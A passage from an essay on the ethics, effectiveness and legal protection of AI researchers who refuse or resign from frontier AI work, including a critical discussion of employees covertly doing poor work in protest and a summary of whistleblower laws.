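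Robinson explained more precisely than Coxon how things go wrong. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted the care that people expect at a nuclear plant, and he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports. Readers can test his argument against OpenAI's record without accepting his fears about extinction.

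OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Its September halt had ended two days before the essay appeared, so Robinson can't take credit for the halt. Google could give up Maven in one announcement, but a company can't change its culture that way. If OpenAI becomes more careful over the next year, it will be hard to separate Robinson's influence from that of new laws, further accidents or colleagues who stayed.

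### Why did some refusals work better than others?

The refusers who won clear concessions asked for something their employer could grant quickly and without much harm to its business. Google could do without Maven, and OpenAI could survive criticism from former staff. Coxon wants AI companies to slow the work their entire business depends on, and each company fears that its rivals would carry on. No employee has yet won a lasting concession that large by resigning.

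Refusals are more effective when many people join them and the company cannot replace those people. The most successful threat to quit an AI company brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. It showed that staff can overrule a board if nearly all of them act together, although these employees were not asking for more caution. If the same people had refused to train a dangerous model, OpenAI probably could not have trained it.

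No safety protest has come close to that share of a company's staff. The July signers were numerous but made no threat, while Coxon and Robinson left but took few people with them. In a protest that combined large numbers with a refusal to work, several hundred researchers might commit to stop capabilities work by a certain date unless their companies accepted outside inspections. This would put far more pressure on the companies than a letter or a single resignation, and the participants would have to give up much more.

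Individuals who refused have had influence mostly through what they did afterwards. Rotblat spent decades on arms control, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts people in government and the AI companies read. These cases make refusal look more influential than it usually is, because resignations that achieve little are less likely to become famous. But researchers who quietly chose not to apply might also have slowed hiring without anyone recording it.

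### Do departures leave less cautious people behind?

Hirschman's example of the railways suggests that if the most worried employees leave first, fewer people will remain to object when managers want to cut a safeguard. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about extinction. If 100 of the 300 resign and only a fifth of their replacements share the worry, the worried group shrinks from 30 percent of the staff to 22 percent. The loss could be worse if the people who leave held senior safety jobs.

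The loss of caution from a single resignation can be easier to offset. If a worried employee's resignation leads just one colleague to take the danger as seriously, the company is no less cautious than before. Coxon's may well have done this, given how quickly senior colleagues supported him, though nobody has measured opinion inside Anthropic before and after he left.

OpenAI's experience in 2024 fits Hirschman's warning best, since it lost about half its AGI safety staff and the leaders of its superalignment team in a short time. But by 2026 it had about 200 safety staff, by one count, and was willing to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The count may include people who do different work from the earlier group, and Robinson's essay is a reason to doubt that the culture recovered along with the headcount. Still, OpenAI had people able to raise an alarm even after the departures.

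Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 because they thought they could develop AI more responsibly. The founders' departure deprived OpenAI of some of the people most worried about AI's risks and gave it a powerful rival. It may have been very valuable if Anthropic has made the whole industry more careful, but if Anthropic has mainly sped up the race, its founders would have done better to leave without starting another AI company.

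## When is refusal a duty, and how much must a person give up?

A refusal that changes little can still be a duty. A soldier must not shoot prisoners, even if the rest of the squad will. But while nearly everyone agrees that an engineer may turn down a job at an AI company, showing that she has a duty to do so requires a much stronger argument.

### From permission to duty

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that a right to do something entitles a person to do it even if it is wrong. An engineer who has a right to refuse an offer from OpenAI therefore owes the company no justification for declining, even if she would have done a lot of good there. But if she has a duty to refuse, she does wrong by accepting.

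Conscientious objectors break a law because they believe obeying it would be wrong. Raz thought a state has more reason to accommodate them when one person's compliance hardly matters than when other people depend on it. For example, an army can spare one pacifist, but a state can't excuse a motorist who objects to stopping for pedestrians. Employers can apply the same distinction, but the result is awkward for AI because the engineers a company can most easily excuse, such as one of fifty on a project, are also those whose refusal achieves the least.

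Unlike a conscript, an engineer can leave. A contract can make leaving expensive, but courts in Britain and the United States won't order an employee to work. An applicant who refuses gives up only an offer, but an employee has made promises and her colleagues have planned around her, so she has a reason to work her notice and hand over her projects properly. Those promises can't oblige her to do something seriously wrong, any more than promising to drive a getaway car obliges the driver to turn up.

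Rare skills can strengthen the case for refusing, but they can also be a reason to delay it. The case for a duty to refuse is strongest when a researcher is the only one who can make a very large training run succeed, because she can't say that someone else would do it. But a person who alone understands the safeguard that keeps a model contained could endanger people by leaving immediately, and may have to train a successor first.

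In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee says that people hold a moral conviction sincerely only if they act consistently with it, judge others by the same standard as themselves, accept the risks of acting on it, and are willing to explain it to others. An engineer who condemns OpenAI's researchers while doing the same work at Anthropic isn't judging them by the standard she applies to herself, unless she can point to a real difference between the companies.

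### A test for harmful jobs

People who want to do good sometimes consider taking a harmful job because they expect its benefits to outweigh the harm. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, advises against this in the vast majority of cases but gives a procedure for finding exceptions.

1. Add up the benefits and harms, including hidden ones such as damage to your reputation and character, and the example you set. If the harms are greater, decline.
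2. If you are highly confident that the benefits are at least 100 times the harms, they plausibly outweigh other moral objections. People who care mainly about consequences might accept a ratio of 10, while those who put more weight on rights might want 1,000.
3. If the ratio is between 1 and 100, ask whether you would be harming people as a means to your end, whether they have not consented, whether anyone is exploited, and whether the arrangement is unjust. If any answer is yes, it is probably best to decline.

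When the harm is only a side effect and raises none of these problems, benefits two to five times as large as the harm may be enough.

80,000 Hours applies the procedure to a banker who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to a malaria charity. The gift saves about seven lives, which the organisation values as highly as $4 million given to randomly chosen Americans. It estimates that an average finance job does about $70,000 of harm a year, so the benefits are about 57 times the harm. The banker therefore still has to answer the questions in the third step. A banker can pass if the job is trading against rich investors who understand the risks, but not if it involves deceiving borrowers to sell them mortgages.

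Suppose an AI company offers an engineer a job training larger models, and she plans to give away much of her pay. If her work raises the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, as in the earlier example, it causes 82 expected deaths. At the banker's rate of about $7,000 a life, she would have to give roughly $590,000 to offset those deaths and $59 million to save 100 times as many people. If she gives less, the third step applies. Billions of people have not agreed to the risk, and the company's owners would receive a large share of the gains, so she should decline even though she isn't using anyone's death as a means. She may also have underestimated the harm. If her work raises the risk by one in a million, even $59 million would only offset the expected deaths.

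The company also offers a security specialist a job protecting its models from theft. Suppose he lowers the risk of extinction by ten in a billion, because reckless groups can't steal the models, but raises it by one in a billion, because the company can build them with more confidence. The benefit is only ten times the harm, and nobody has consented to his work either. But he endangers the same people he protects, and each of them is safer overall. His case is therefore very different from killing one patient to save five others with the organs. Nobody seems to have grounds to complain about a choice that lowers their own chance of being killed, so he can probably accept the job.

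An engineer who thinks her company makes the world safer by winning the race could defend herself in the same way, but it is harder for her to be confident in that defence. Her work makes models more powerful even if the race argument is wrong, while the specialist's work does some good even if the company should never have existed. 80,000 Hours advises particular caution when a person stands to gain money, influence or status from the harm, and she would gain all three. The specialist's defence would also fail if managers ignored their security staff, or if he could prevent more harm by protecting hospitals.

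*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* advises people, without requiring any calculation, to avoid jobs that are illegal or that would be illegal if voters understood what they involved. It gives the creation of very powerful AI systems as an example. The engineer's job fails this test and the specialist's probably passes, since few voters would ban protecting dangerous models from thieves. However, applying the rule requires guessing what an informed public would prohibit, and its proposer admits that it gives the wrong answer when any workable ban would also stop closely related work that does good.

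### How much can morality demand?

Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people must prevent very bad things whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. By that standard, no salary could excuse someone who knowingly caused 82 expected deaths. Many philosophers think this standard is too demanding. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight, so they don't have to sacrifice everything whenever strangers would gain more.

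Shelly Kagan objected that a permission to give one's own interests extra weight would go too far. If I may let a stranger die to keep my savings, the same extra weight might let me kill a rich uncle to inherit his money. The natural fix is to let people favour themselves when they decide whether to help, but much less when they decide whether to harm. On this view, an accountant who won't give up a career to campaign against superintelligence has a good excuse, while an engineer who trains larger models because the pay is excellent has a poor one.

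The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. An engineer who left that income for a $300,000 job would lose $1.2 million a year, but would still earn more than three times as much as a typical American household. The harm from that loss depends on gamma, the number Jones used to measure how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. If gamma is 2, falling from $1.5 million to $300,000 reduces wellbeing only a fifteenth as much as falling from $100,000 to $20,000. If gamma is 1, the two falls are equally bad, because each divides income by five.

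High pay therefore usually weakens the excuse, because giving up a luxury isn't a hardship and well-paid staff can save enough to leave. It also makes staying more tempting, which may be a reason to blame people less harshly. The excuse is stronger for a new graduate with debts, or for someone whose wealth is nearly all in shares that the company could take back. Kokotajlo was in that position when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Many people would admire his choice without thinking that everyone in his place had to make it.

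Resigning can mean losing more than a salary. An engineer working in the United States on an H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after resigning to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Her children may have to change schools mid-year, and a sick relative may depend on her health insurance. These are serious reasons not to resign tomorrow, but weaker reasons to still be training models in three years, because she can look for another employer while being paid or ask to move to less dangerous work.

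### Acting without knowing which moral theory is right

The engineer may not know whether to judge the job by its consequences or by the rights of the people it endangers. Philosophers are divided too. In a survey of 931 philosophers that 80,000 Hours cites, 26 percent favoured deontology, 24 percent consequentialism and 18 percent virtue ethics. Deontology includes duties that good results can't simply override.

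MacAskill has defended treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. Suppose the engineer is 70 percent confident in a theory on which taking the job is slightly better than her alternative (+10), and gives the other 30 percent to a theory on which taking it is a serious wrong (−100). The expected value of taking the job is (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 100), or −23, so she should decline even though she thinks the job is probably fine.

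These scores are partly arbitrary, because the two theories have no common unit. A theory with enormous stakes can also outweigh the others. On a total view with 100 trillion future people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 100,000 lives. Someone who gave that view only a 1 percent chance of being right might still let it decide everything.

She could instead follow whichever theory she finds most plausible, but then she would ignore even a 49 percent chance that she was doing something terrible. Another proposal is that she imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates bargain. The consequentialists might agree that she should turn down the job training models in return for a safety job that the other delegates could tolerate.

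Caution is easier when some option is acceptable on every plausible theory. 80,000 Hours thinks it is morally safest to avoid seriously harmful careers as long as other careers also do a lot of good. That advice suits the engineer, who could build medical software. It helps the specialist less, because by refusing he may fail to prevent a theft that kills people, which would also be wrong on some theories.

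### Open refusal or quietly doing bad work?

Someone who objects to a project but doesn't want to resign might stay and secretly do bad work. A 2026 post called *OpenAI employees* urged the company's staff to do this after OpenAI accepted a military contract on terms that, according to the post, Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. The post said they didn't have to quit and were only "obligated to stop doing good work".

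Many replies objected to the dishonesty. One reader argued that every contract contains an unwritten promise that neither side is secretly trying to harm the other. An employee who breaks it deceives the person who hired her and the colleagues who rely on her, when she could resign instead. One critic of the post had protested outside OpenAI over the danger of extinction, so sympathy for the company doesn't explain the objection.

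Defenders replied that employees owe their employer the work they agreed to do, not devotion to the chief executive's aims. They also argued that OpenAI had broken faith first, by abandoning the charitable purpose some staff had joined for. The first reply supports doing no more than the contract requires, which trade unions sometimes organise openly as a "work-to-rule", but it doesn't support pretending to do a job. The second is stronger, since a person who breaks a promise can't always insist that others keep theirs, but it justifies leaving at least as well as it justifies deceit.

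Secretly doing bad work in protest could also make people less safe. An engineer who does this may not delay a powerful model, and may leave it with faults that nobody finds before release. Nobody learns from her protest, because her managers see only a poor employee. She fails Brownlee's last two conditions, since she avoids the risks of acting on her conviction and explains it to no one.

Deception isn't always wrong. 80,000 Hours points out that Oskar Schindler deliberately ran his munitions factory inefficiently while he protected 1,200 Jewish workers. If he had refused openly, those workers would probably have died. An engineer in San Francisco can object to a project without endangering anyone, so his justification doesn't apply to her. She can also refuse one task openly and offer to do another, which is honest and gives her manager a chance to reassign her, though her manager might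 dismiss her instead.

### Does the law protect people who refuse?

Most of the relevant laws protect people who report a danger, not people who refuse to add to it. California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, protects both to some extent. It forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. But according to the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), someone who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that it happened, while someone who refuses a task must show that the task would actually have been illegal. Training a larger model is legal, so this rule doesn't help an engineer who refuses to do it.

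SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect in 2026, adds protection for whistleblowers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a breach of it, such as a company's false statement about catastrophic risk. When a catastrophic danger breaks no law, only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are protected for reporting it. The danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people protected and left out contractors.

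SB 53 also limits whom an employee can tell. The text on FindLaw lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. It doesn't list journalists or the public, so it wouldn't cover a warning like Coxon's. But SB 53 has slightly widened the older right to refuse, because it makes publishing false statements about catastrophic risk illegal. An engineer whose manager told her to help write such a statement could now refuse with legal protection.

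According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The directive protects them from retaliation, but AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, says this applies only if EU law governs their contracts. A worker in California can send the AI Office a confidential report but can't count on the directive to protect her job.

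The US still has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a "substantial and specific danger". Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither the bill nor current federal whistleblower law gives an engineer a general right to refuse legal work that she thinks endangers the public.

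| Protection | Reporting a danger | Refusing a task |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Yes, if the employee reasonably suspects a violation | Only if the task would be illegal |
| SB 53 | Yes, for violations; for legal but catastrophic dangers, only some staff | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | No |
| Grassley's bill (not yet law) | Yes, including dangers that break no law | No |
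| End of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms | Lets former staff criticise the company publicly | No |

Professional codes set duties for engineers but can't protect those who follow them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, tells members in its code to avoid harm and to report risks, if necessary by blowing the whistle. Programmers don't need a licence, so an employer can ignore the code. British doctors have much stronger protection under the Abortion Act 1967, which lets them refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in an abortion, unless it is needed to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury.

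An engineer might get some help from discrimination law. American employers must try to accommodate religious beliefs, and regulators include moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. A British tribunal ruled in 2009 that a belief about climate change and the duties that follow from it could qualify for similar protection. A belief that building superintelligence is wrong might qualify too, but a company could reasonably say it can't employ someone to train models if they refuse to do it.

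Even a good law may not help someone who can't show why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. California eases this problem by requiring an employee to show only that her report or refusal contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

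Congress has protected workers in other dangerous industries who refuse unsafe work. Truck drivers may refuse to drive a vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition will seriously injure them or the public, and they don't have to prove that driving it would be a crime. A similar rule for AI would let engineers refuse to work on a training run because of a specific danger, such as a broken safeguard, but probably not because of a general fear of superintelligence.

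Legal limits on AI development could protect people who refuse to break them, even if the limits don't mention refusal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government cap how fast a company's models gain capabilities. If Congress passed it and a manager in California ordered an engineer to break such a cap, existing state law would protect the engineer if she refused.
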